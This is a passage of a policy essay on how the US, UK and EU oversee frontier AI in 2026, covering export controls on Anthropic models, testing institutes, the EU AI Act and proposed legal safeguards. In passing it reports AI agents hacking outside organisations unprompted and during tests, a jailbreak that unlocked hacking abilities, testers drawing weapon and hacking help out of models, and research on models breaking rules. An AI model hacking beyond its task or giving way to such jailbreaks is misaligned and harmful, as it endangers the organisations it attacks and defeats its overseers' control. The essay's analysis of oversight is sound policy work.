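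The government used export controls, which usually require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so a licence requirement can apply even within a California office. The licence requirement was enough to shut down an online product with customers everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the episode as the first known American use of these powers in this way.

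Export control is an odd way to deal with an unsafe product, because it depends on who receives the technology. An American criminal could do as much damage with Fable as a foreign one, but the order itself would have let the American keep using the model. The order protected the public from both only because Anthropic turned the model off completely.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that officials said gave users the abilities of Mythos. The worry was reasonable. Anthropic itself had kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If anyone could turn Fable into Mythos with a simple trick, Anthropic had released something it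 considered too dangerous to release.

Anthropic said the trick was much less serious than that. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, which people who defend software do every day. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The company also complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of the problem.

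Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the danger. Its evidence also covers only one demonstration, and a skilled attacker might have found something worse with the same method. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, taking Fable offline would have removed little of the danger while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Outsiders cannot settle the argument because the government did not disclose the risks it had identified.

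The company did not object to the power itself. "We believe the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments," it said, through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

### The terms of release

In the last full week of June, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

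Four weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The disclaimer covered only the voluntary system, so Commerce didn't break it by using another law. But a developer that read the order on 2 June would hardly have guessed that it might need Lutnick's approval by the end of the month.

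Some of the government's influence seems to have outlasted the formal controls. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic said Mythos 5 had clearance for release to American organisations, and that the company would "coordinate with the government" on giving the model to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic may have wanted to do this anyway, since it had limited access to earlier Mythos models by choice. But it also knew that Commerce could bring the controls back as quickly as it had lifted them.

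At about the same time, the White House made a similar demand of OpenAI, but as a request. It asked the company to limit its then-unreleased GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", which sounds more like reluctant cooperation than refusal.

The request to OpenAI is evidence that officials were worried about the hacking abilities of the newest models, whoever made them, and were not simply punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon. They also let Fable back on the market while the government was still fighting Anthropic in court, which would be strange if they had wanted to ruin the company.

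OpenAI did get gentler treatment. The simplest explanation is timing. A request may be enough when a company hasn't released its model, but officials who think a public model is dangerous need it offline at once. They may also have trusted OpenAI more or liked it better, but two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### The September accord and the FTC

By September the main worry was AI agents that hacked other companies without anyone telling them to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such incidents. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the growing alarm and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But on 29 September he persuaded leading companies to sign a safety accord.

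Baker Botts describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use for risks that include hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Internal teams make sure the monitoring works, and outside auditors assess it independently. A committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and has any problems fixed.

A company that did all these checks properly would probably catch many faults earlier. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. The accord could leave the government as badly informed as the FAA was about the 737 MAX, unless the incident-reporting system that Emil Michael is designing makes companies share what their auditors find.

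The FTC was already investigating leading AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Baker Botts says the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. That would make it the most intrusive federal inquiry into frontier AI so far. Favouritism is a little less likely because the inquiry covers several companies.

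The inquiry might also give the accord some force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company publicly promised independent audits and then didn't have them done, the agency could argue that the company had broken the law. This would work only for promises clear enough to test in court, and some commentators already doubt that the accord's promises are clear enough.

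The FTC can punish a company for exaggerating how safe its product is, but it would find it harder to act against a company that was honest about its model's dangers. The agency also works slowly, usually after the harm has happened.

The Federal Trade Commission has also been under pressure from the administration's other goals. The 2025 plan proposed reviewing the agency's old AI cases for anything that might burden innovation, and Trump's December order asked its chairman for a policy statement that would help override some state laws. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised to enforce existing law strictly. He has also warned companies against using safety fears to win rules that keep out competitors. He may be right about some of them, but he now has to investigate the industry while sitting on the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes keeping that industry ahead.

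### Which explanation fits best?

The permanent arrangements are largely as lenient as one would expect from a government that puts promoting AI first. The administration has no licensing system, wants no new regulator, discourages state laws and relies on companies to check themselves. Its testing centre is tiny. An order that Trump was about to sign was delayed over worries about competition.

In June, the government pulled Anthropic's best product from customers around the world, even though the company was preparing to list its shares and had recently been valued at $965 billion. A government that cared only about American success would not have done this. Officials accepted harm to the industry because they thought the danger was worse.

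Concern for national security explains which dangers officials act on. They focused on hacking in both June cases, and Lutnick's mission for the centre, the 2025 plan and Trump's June order all emphasise cyberattacks. The government has shown much less interest in dangers that don't look like weapons an enemy could use. But if security were the main goal, it's hard to see why officials would leave their specialist testers with so little money and no permanent head. The NSA's secret budget may provide plenty of money and staff for this work, which would weaken the objection, but outsiders can't check.

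The government's actions in June look most like unpredictable discretion. Transformer's complaint that they were arbitrary still holds, since outsiders don't fully know the terms on which officials ended the ban. Any government might have to improvise when a new danger appears, so one episode doesn't prove that this one will always act this way. But by November it had not published a general test for when it would take a model off the market.

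These explanations can all be partly true, and the first helps to explain the last. Because the administration didn't want rules that might slow companies down, it had few ordinary powers to use when a model frightened it. It could ask companies to cooperate or use an emergency power. Companies therefore get very light oversight most of the time and an abrupt order when officials become alarmed.

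This can be bad for safety as well as for business. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost its developer $900 million, and fixing a fault before release would cost $40 million. If the developer knows that the government bans models with this fault, the repair might cut the risk of a shutdown from 10% to 1%. That saves an expected $81 million, so the repair is worth it. If the developer has little idea what officials care about, the same repair might cut the risk only from 10% to 8%. The expected saving is then $18 million, and a company that thinks only about money will skip the repair.

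Uncertainty could have the opposite effect on a nervous company, which might fix every problem it could find or ask the government for advice before each release. The June ban probably made developers more willing to talk to officials. But a company that is mainly trying to avoid another ban will work on whatever it thinks officials are worried about at the time, which in 2026 has usually been hacking.

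## The same conflict in Britain and the European Union

The American record alone can't show whether oversight suffers because one government has several roles or because the Trump administration dislikes regulation. Britain and the European Union also promote and oversee AI from the same part of government, but their leaders talk much more about safety than the president does. If combining the roles were enough to silence testers or prevent enforcement, it should have done so there too.

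### A testing institute among the promoters

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It tests frontier models, often before their release, but has never licensed them. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department also carried out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which includes new computing capacity and "AI Growth Zones", according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) records a debate in which the minister who answered for safety also promoted an investment unit with almost £500 million and a scheme to relax rules for trials of new products.

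Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. At the same time, the government signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The same department was therefore testing Anthropic's models and looking for ways to use them.

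Meyer's headline now looks too strong, because the institute has kept studying how models break rules and escape control. The AI Now Institute raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI.

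In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). This kept promotion and testing together and moved both closer to the prime minister, much as the American testing centre has moved closer to the White House.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. These departments share control of a £500 million fund that invests in companies such as Isomorphic Labs, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google, so the British government has a financial link to a company whose models it tests. The link is indirect because Isomorphic designs drugs and doesn't sell frontier models.

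It isn't clear how much Narayan controls. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, worries that Burnham has spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

### What the institute has published

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, republished from the New York Times, reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Gemini. They got one chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and took only about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute was still in the old department at the time, so its deal with Anthropic had not stopped its testers from criticising Claude.

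In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has also published research on "cheating", in which a model acts outside its task or breaks explicit rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the institute's warning that cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve.

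This openness has limits. For safety reasons, The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe. The institute tells companies about the problems it finds so they can fix them, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out of its public reports.

Money helps to explain the difference from the American centre. The British government has backed the institute, which employs about 100 people, with £360 million. That total seems to cover several years, so a fairer comparison is the Associated Press's estimate that the institute's annual budget is eight times the American centre's. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, arguing that "the economic opportunities from AI will only be realised" if the country can withstand AI-enabled threats, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

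This is a promoter's argument for safety, and it seems to have worked, as Biber would expect when one goal serves another. But Britain also buys most of its frontier AI from American companies. A critical report on Claude does British industry very little harm and may help British customers choose a product. The same report would be more awkward for the Commerce Department, because it wants to sell American models abroad.

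The institute's most striking criticism was of the whole industry. On 29 November its two directors sent Burnham a letter, which the institute published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

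Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was calling for an international agreement on AI safety that day, so the warning helped his case. He also announced a cabinet committee, which he would chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The letter shows that testers near a prime minister can write candidly, and that a prime minister who agrees with them can get their warning heard. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if he wanted to keep a warning quiet.

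### Testing without the power to stop a release

The institute can't make a company hand over a model, let alone block one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it highly effective but say that its access, which depends on companies' goodwill, has been under threat. A government can also cut off access. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

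If the institute found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, the British government would have no AI law it could use to stop the release. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator with power to pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the committee's plan, in which ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. The testers could keep their working relationships with companies because the regulator would issue the orders.

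In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned about the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*), so its proposal goes well beyond frontier models. At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI in some way, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators had told the committee in February that new powers wouldn't be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

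Many British regulators also have a mild promotional duty. Under section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, they must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they use their regulatory powers, and act only when action is needed and proportionate. This *growth duty* doesn't require them to promote any particular company, and they can still decide that safety matters more. But it gives companies another argument against strict decisions, which cautious officials then have to answer.

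The growth duty doesn't bind the institute, which isn't a regulator, but ministers could extend it to a new AI regulator by order. It is hard to predict whether this would matter. The data-protection regulator has been monitoring the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents while proposing to temporarily relax parts of data protection law for innovators, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A regulator may be able to do both well, especially if it doesn't relax the rules for companies it is investigating.

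Narayan promised in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary". The government planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The previous government had also promised AI legislation but did not deliver it. The government's promotion of AI may therefore have done more to limit the testers' powers than to silence them, though a shortage of parliamentary time and disagreement about what a bill should contain could also explain the delay.

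### The European enforcer inside the Commission

The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, which also helps finance computing centres for European AI developers and encourages businesses to adopt AI.

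Article 70 of the Act sets a higher standard for the national authorities that enforce most of the other rules. They must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them adequate money, staff and equipment. A company or citizen could cite the article if a minister interfered, though it doesn't require a government to put the authorities in a separate ministry.

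The Act has no matching guarantee for the AI Office. The EU treaties require the Commission as a whole to be independent and forbid its members to take instructions from governments or other bodies. That protects the Office from a French president who wants leniency for a French company, but not from its own directorate or from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for both promotion and enforcement. The Commission's role as a user of AI is less of a problem, because a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, checks whether EU institutions follow the Act.

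### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

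A ban could hurt a company more than a fine, as Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam points out in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide sales, or about 11 days' worth. If a quarter of those sales were in the EU, a ban of about 44 days would lose the company the same amount in sales. The Office may therefore get results by threatening a ban without having to impose one.

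Within a month the Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Providers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

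The EU AI Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Under voluntary oversight, by contrast, a company could have refused to disclose more. But legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties mainly concern models on the EU market, whereas these models misbehaved in the companies' own tests.

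Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says supervision before August was "very cooperative". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he says the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the facilities are ready, the AI Office will probably have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

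The Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. But its general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A hospital that thought a frontier developer had neglected those duties could use the tool only if its complaint also involved something the tool covers.

These are early enforcement steps. Accounts up to early December mention questions to companies but no fines or recalls under the model rules. The Commission's record under other digital laws suggests it is willing to go further. It opened a formal investigation of X in January over sexualised images made with Grok, and in July it fined Google €890 million for breaking competition rules for large platforms.

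All of these companies are American, though. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on American technology, so strict enforcement against them may even help it promote European AI. A serious finding against Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a much harder test of the AI Office's independence.

### Simplifying the Act

The Commission was more responsive to industry on the timetable. In November 2025 it proposed simplifying the Act, arguing that companies needed technical standards and guidance before they could comply with the rules for high-risk AI, and that lower costs would make Europe more competitive. The argument about competitiveness is plainly promotional, but the lack of standards and guidance would be a good reason for delay even at an agency with no promotional role, since inspectors can't easily enforce a rule if nobody has explained how to meet it.

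The resulting law delayed most high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026. The Commission's aim of promoting AI helped to delay the high-risk rules, but the powers over frontier models, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI, still began on schedule.

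### What the three governments have in common

| | US testing centre | British AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion in the same organisation | Trade and American AI leadership | AI strategy and public-sector adoption | Computing centres and business adoption |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can require it |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall it |
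| Public record in 2026 | Stopped publishing evaluations | Critical findings on leading models | Formal requests, but no fines reported |

Combining the roles can't by itself explain the American centre's silence, because the British institute has published critical findings from inside two departments that promote AI. The institute had specialists whom companies were willing to work with, political leaders who wanted the results, and far more money than the American centre. An American administration could provide all of these without moving its testers out of the Commerce Department.

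Effective enforcement seems to need a law that doesn't depend on the promoter's goodwill. In the EU, the European Parliament and the national governments wrote the AI Office's powers and their starting date into the Act in 2024, before the Commission turned to simplification. To delay those powers, officials would have had to get another law through the same institutions. The British and American governments could leave their testers without such powers by not proposing a bill.

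Neither European case shows what happens when oversight would seriously hurt the government's own plans. Britain's testers have criticised foreign products, and the EU has begun by questioning foreign companies. The British institute may be the first to face such a conflict, now that the Cabinet Office is responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. If the institute's testers found a dangerous fault in a model that thousands of officials used every day, they would have to report it to the department that had encouraged its use.

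## Ways to protect AI oversight from promotion and from the buyer

Testers who find a fault in a model that their own government promotes or uses may face pressure from superiors. A superior can dismiss the head of the testing office, cut its budget, classify its report, or keep asking for more tests until the model is in service. Legal protections exist against all of these, but most work against only one or two.

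American lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can't dismiss its leaders at will. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that this protection isn't enough to stop an industry from dominating its regulator. Companies can lobby the members of Congress who set the agency's budget, or offer its officials better-paid jobs. For example, the law protected the heads of the Consumer Product Safety Commission from dismissal, but by 2007, when companies recalled millions of toys over lead paint and other hazards, the commission had less than half its 1980 staff.

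Barkow focuses more on where an agency's money comes from, what jobs its officials may take after they leave, whether states can enforce the same rules, and whether the agency can publish information that voters will care about. She was mainly worried about pressure from industry, but a government department that wants to use a model can be harder to resist, because its head can call the president directly.

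### A separate agency, or a wall inside one

A separate agency protects testers from the department that promotes or buys AI, though not from a president who directs both. A new agency also takes time to build. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who disliked the pause would have good reason to staff the department quickly with people who would write weak rules.

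A cheaper option is to leave the testers where they are and protect their independence by law. Congress created an office like this in the Pentagon in 1983 so that the people who developed weapons wouldn't be the only ones judging whether the weapons worked. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports directly to the defence secretary and sends Congress a report every year. The testers stay close to the equipment and the people who use it.

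In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. He could do this because Congress had required the office by law but hadn't set its size. A law protecting the independence of AI testers at the Commerce Department would have the same weakness unless it also set a minimum budget or number of staff.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

A board with several members makes it harder to bury a finding, since any member who disagrees can publish a dissent. This protection depends on dissenters keeping their jobs. Boards are also slower than a single head, and they can't function if too many seats are empty.

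Until recently, the law let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats anyway, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

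Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that officials who use it act for him, so he must be able to dismiss them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection because it saw the commission's work as mostly legislative and judicial. Roberts answered that the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in federal court, all of which he considered executive.

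Congress probably can't protect the leaders of an AI regulator from dismissal if the regulator can license models, fine developers or order models off the market. The similar protection for members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now doubtful too.

Roberts defended the result by appealing to accountability, much as Breyer defended his central group. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that agencies shielded from the president often become more obedient to Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

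The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is an exception. *Slaughter* left its status undecided, and in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because of a "distinct historical tradition" that goes back to the first national banks. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. An AI regulator has no such tradition to rely on. Placing it inside the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't help either, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is there and its director lost removal protection in 2020.

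### What Congress can still do

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require a minimum number of members to be present before a board acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. It can also require Senate consent for appointments and set procedures the agency must follow. The service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

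For an AI oversight board, much depends on what happens when it can't act. If a five-member board needs four votes to publish a test report and the president's party has three seats, the president can block every report by dismissing the other two members. If the board instead publishes every report after 60 days unless four members vote to withhold it, dismissing those two leaves him one vote short of withholding any report. He would need the Senate to confirm a replacement who agreed with him. He might still order the staff not to publish, but that would openly break the law.

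A body that only tested models and reported the results might even keep leaders who are protected from removal. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may simply help Congress legislate. This is uncertain, because the Court took the phrase from an older case about who may appoint officials and declined to say where executive power ends.

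Congress could better protect testers from the president's control by placing them in its own branch, as it did with its auditor, the GAO. Only Congress can remove the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. But that official can't enforce the law, and testers who worked for Congress would be exposed to pressure from members who wanted a local company to do well.

After *Slaughter*, an AI overseer can probably have either the power to stop a model or leaders whom the president can't fire, but not both. Congress could get some of each by creating two bodies. Testers whom the president can't fire would publish their findings, and an official who answers to the president would decide what to do about them.

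### Money and fees

An agency funded by fees from the companies it oversees is less exposed to Congress's annual budget fights. The fees needn't be large. If five developers equally shared the cost of a testing centre that runs on $100 million a year, each would pay $20 million a year.

But fees can also give the industry a say in how it is regulated. Every five years the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with drug companies over the fees they will pay and how quickly it will aim to review their products. If an AI tester had to renew its income this way, companies might ask for short deadlines in return.

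Protected funding can also fail if the agency's head declines to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. For an AI oversight agency, Congress could make the payments automatic and require the agency to spend them on testing.

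### A duty to publish results and reasons

Publishing findings makes them harder for a promoter to ignore, because outsiders can ask what the government did about them. The duty to publish should cover decisions as well as test results. If an official lets a model go into service despite a serious finding, the law can require a signed explanation by a fixed date. *Slaughter* doesn't put rules like this at risk, because the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

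Testers can publish the name of the model, the type of danger and the government's response while keeping a dangerous method secret. The main weakness of a duty to publish is that military buyers, who have good reasons to classify some findings about models they use, can also classify findings to avoid embarrassment. A law could therefore require that every classified finding go to named committees of Congress within days, without the buyer editing it first.

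### Accident investigators and inspectors general

The National Transportation Safety Board was originally part of the Transportation Department. In 1974 Congress made it independent because it had concluded that an investigator must be completely separate from the agencies it may have to criticise. The board finds out why accidents happen and publishes recommendations, but it can't make rules or punish anyone. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

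Companies have less to fear from the board than from a regulator, and courts generally can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits over an accident. This probably makes companies more willing to share information. An AI version of the board could have investigated the breach of Hugging Face without also having to decide whether to penalise OpenAI.

Because the board is independent of regulators, it can also blame them, as it did after the ValuJet crash, but those regulators had been free to reject its earlier warning about fires. Such boards usually investigate after harm has occurred, so an AI board would need authority to study near misses and dangerous test results. Its members may also lack protection from dismissal. Trump removed the transportation board's vice chair in May 2025, before *Slaughter* had clarified the legal position.

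Inspectors general work inside departments and investigate waste, fraud and misconduct. An inspector general could find out whether an official had hidden a test result or pressured a tester. They can read internal emails, which an outside board might have trouble getting, but most have few staff who could judge the test itself.

Inspectors general are also easy to remove. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. To protect national security, the defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence or operational matters, although Congress must be notified.

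### States and licensed auditors

State officials don't answer to the president, so they can act even when federal officials who promote AI would rather they didn't. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law is SB 315.

Washington can still press a state to drop a bill. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there and considered it "unfixable". The bill, written by a Republican, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). States also can't control how the Pentagon uses a model, so their oversight is much better at checking promoters than at checking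 the military as a buyer.

Private auditors are even further removed from the government's roles as AI promoter and buyer. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the federal testing centre. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), published by Trahan's office, the sponsors call these bodies "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so the science has to develop quickly.

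The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues the opposite about a similar plan. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. The claim about independence is more convincing if developers choose and pay their own auditors, because a strict auditor may lose the work. The testing centre could instead assign and rotate the auditors, with developers still paying.

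California legislators have tried two ways to ensure the quality of private AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. AB 1405, from the same year, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency that takes reports of misconduct. This would help expose dishonest auditors, but the bill doesn't require anyone to have a model audited.

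### What Congress is considering

Federal proposals differ in who would examine a model and who could stop it.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Developers couldn't deploy without complying with the testing programme |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Private bodies licensed by the testing centre | A court, if a state or federal attorney general asked |
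| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No testing body | Homeland Security Department |
| Sanders–Casar bills, September 2026 | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The new department |
| Anthropic's draft, autumn 2026 | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asked |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Outside reviewers | A federal emergency authority |

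The June draft would do the most to strengthen the existing testing centre. It would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The centre would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology but stay in the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary would appoint its director. A future secretary couldn't abolish the centre, but its director would still owe the job to the official who leads the department's promotion of AI.

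Congress could try to give that director a fixed term. *Slaughter* didn't decide whether Congress may protect officials from removal when a department head appoints them, and earlier cases allowed this protection for some officials with limited duties. A director who licensed auditors for the whole industry might have too much authority to qualify.

State attorneys general could sue developers under the June draft. But the federal government could override a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If a state sued over a model the Pentagon wanted, the Justice Department could take over the case and settle it cheaply.

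The plan that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require the centre to evaluate models before release. But the centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. Under such a rule, a promoter can weaken oversight just by understaffing the centre. If the centre had staff for one full evaluation a month and three developers submitted models in the same month, two models might be released unexamined.

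A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate AI risks. The department has national laboratories with supercomputers, secure buildings and experience of handling nuclear secrets, but it also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis by MIRI, a group that worries about superintelligence, explains that Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan could recommend a new agency, so the department might have to advise Congress on whether to take the work away from it.

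Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The disaster would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These limits would prevent another improvised ban like the one imposed on Anthropic in June, so the company has an obvious interest in them. They would also leave every decision to stop a model with a department that promotes the industry.

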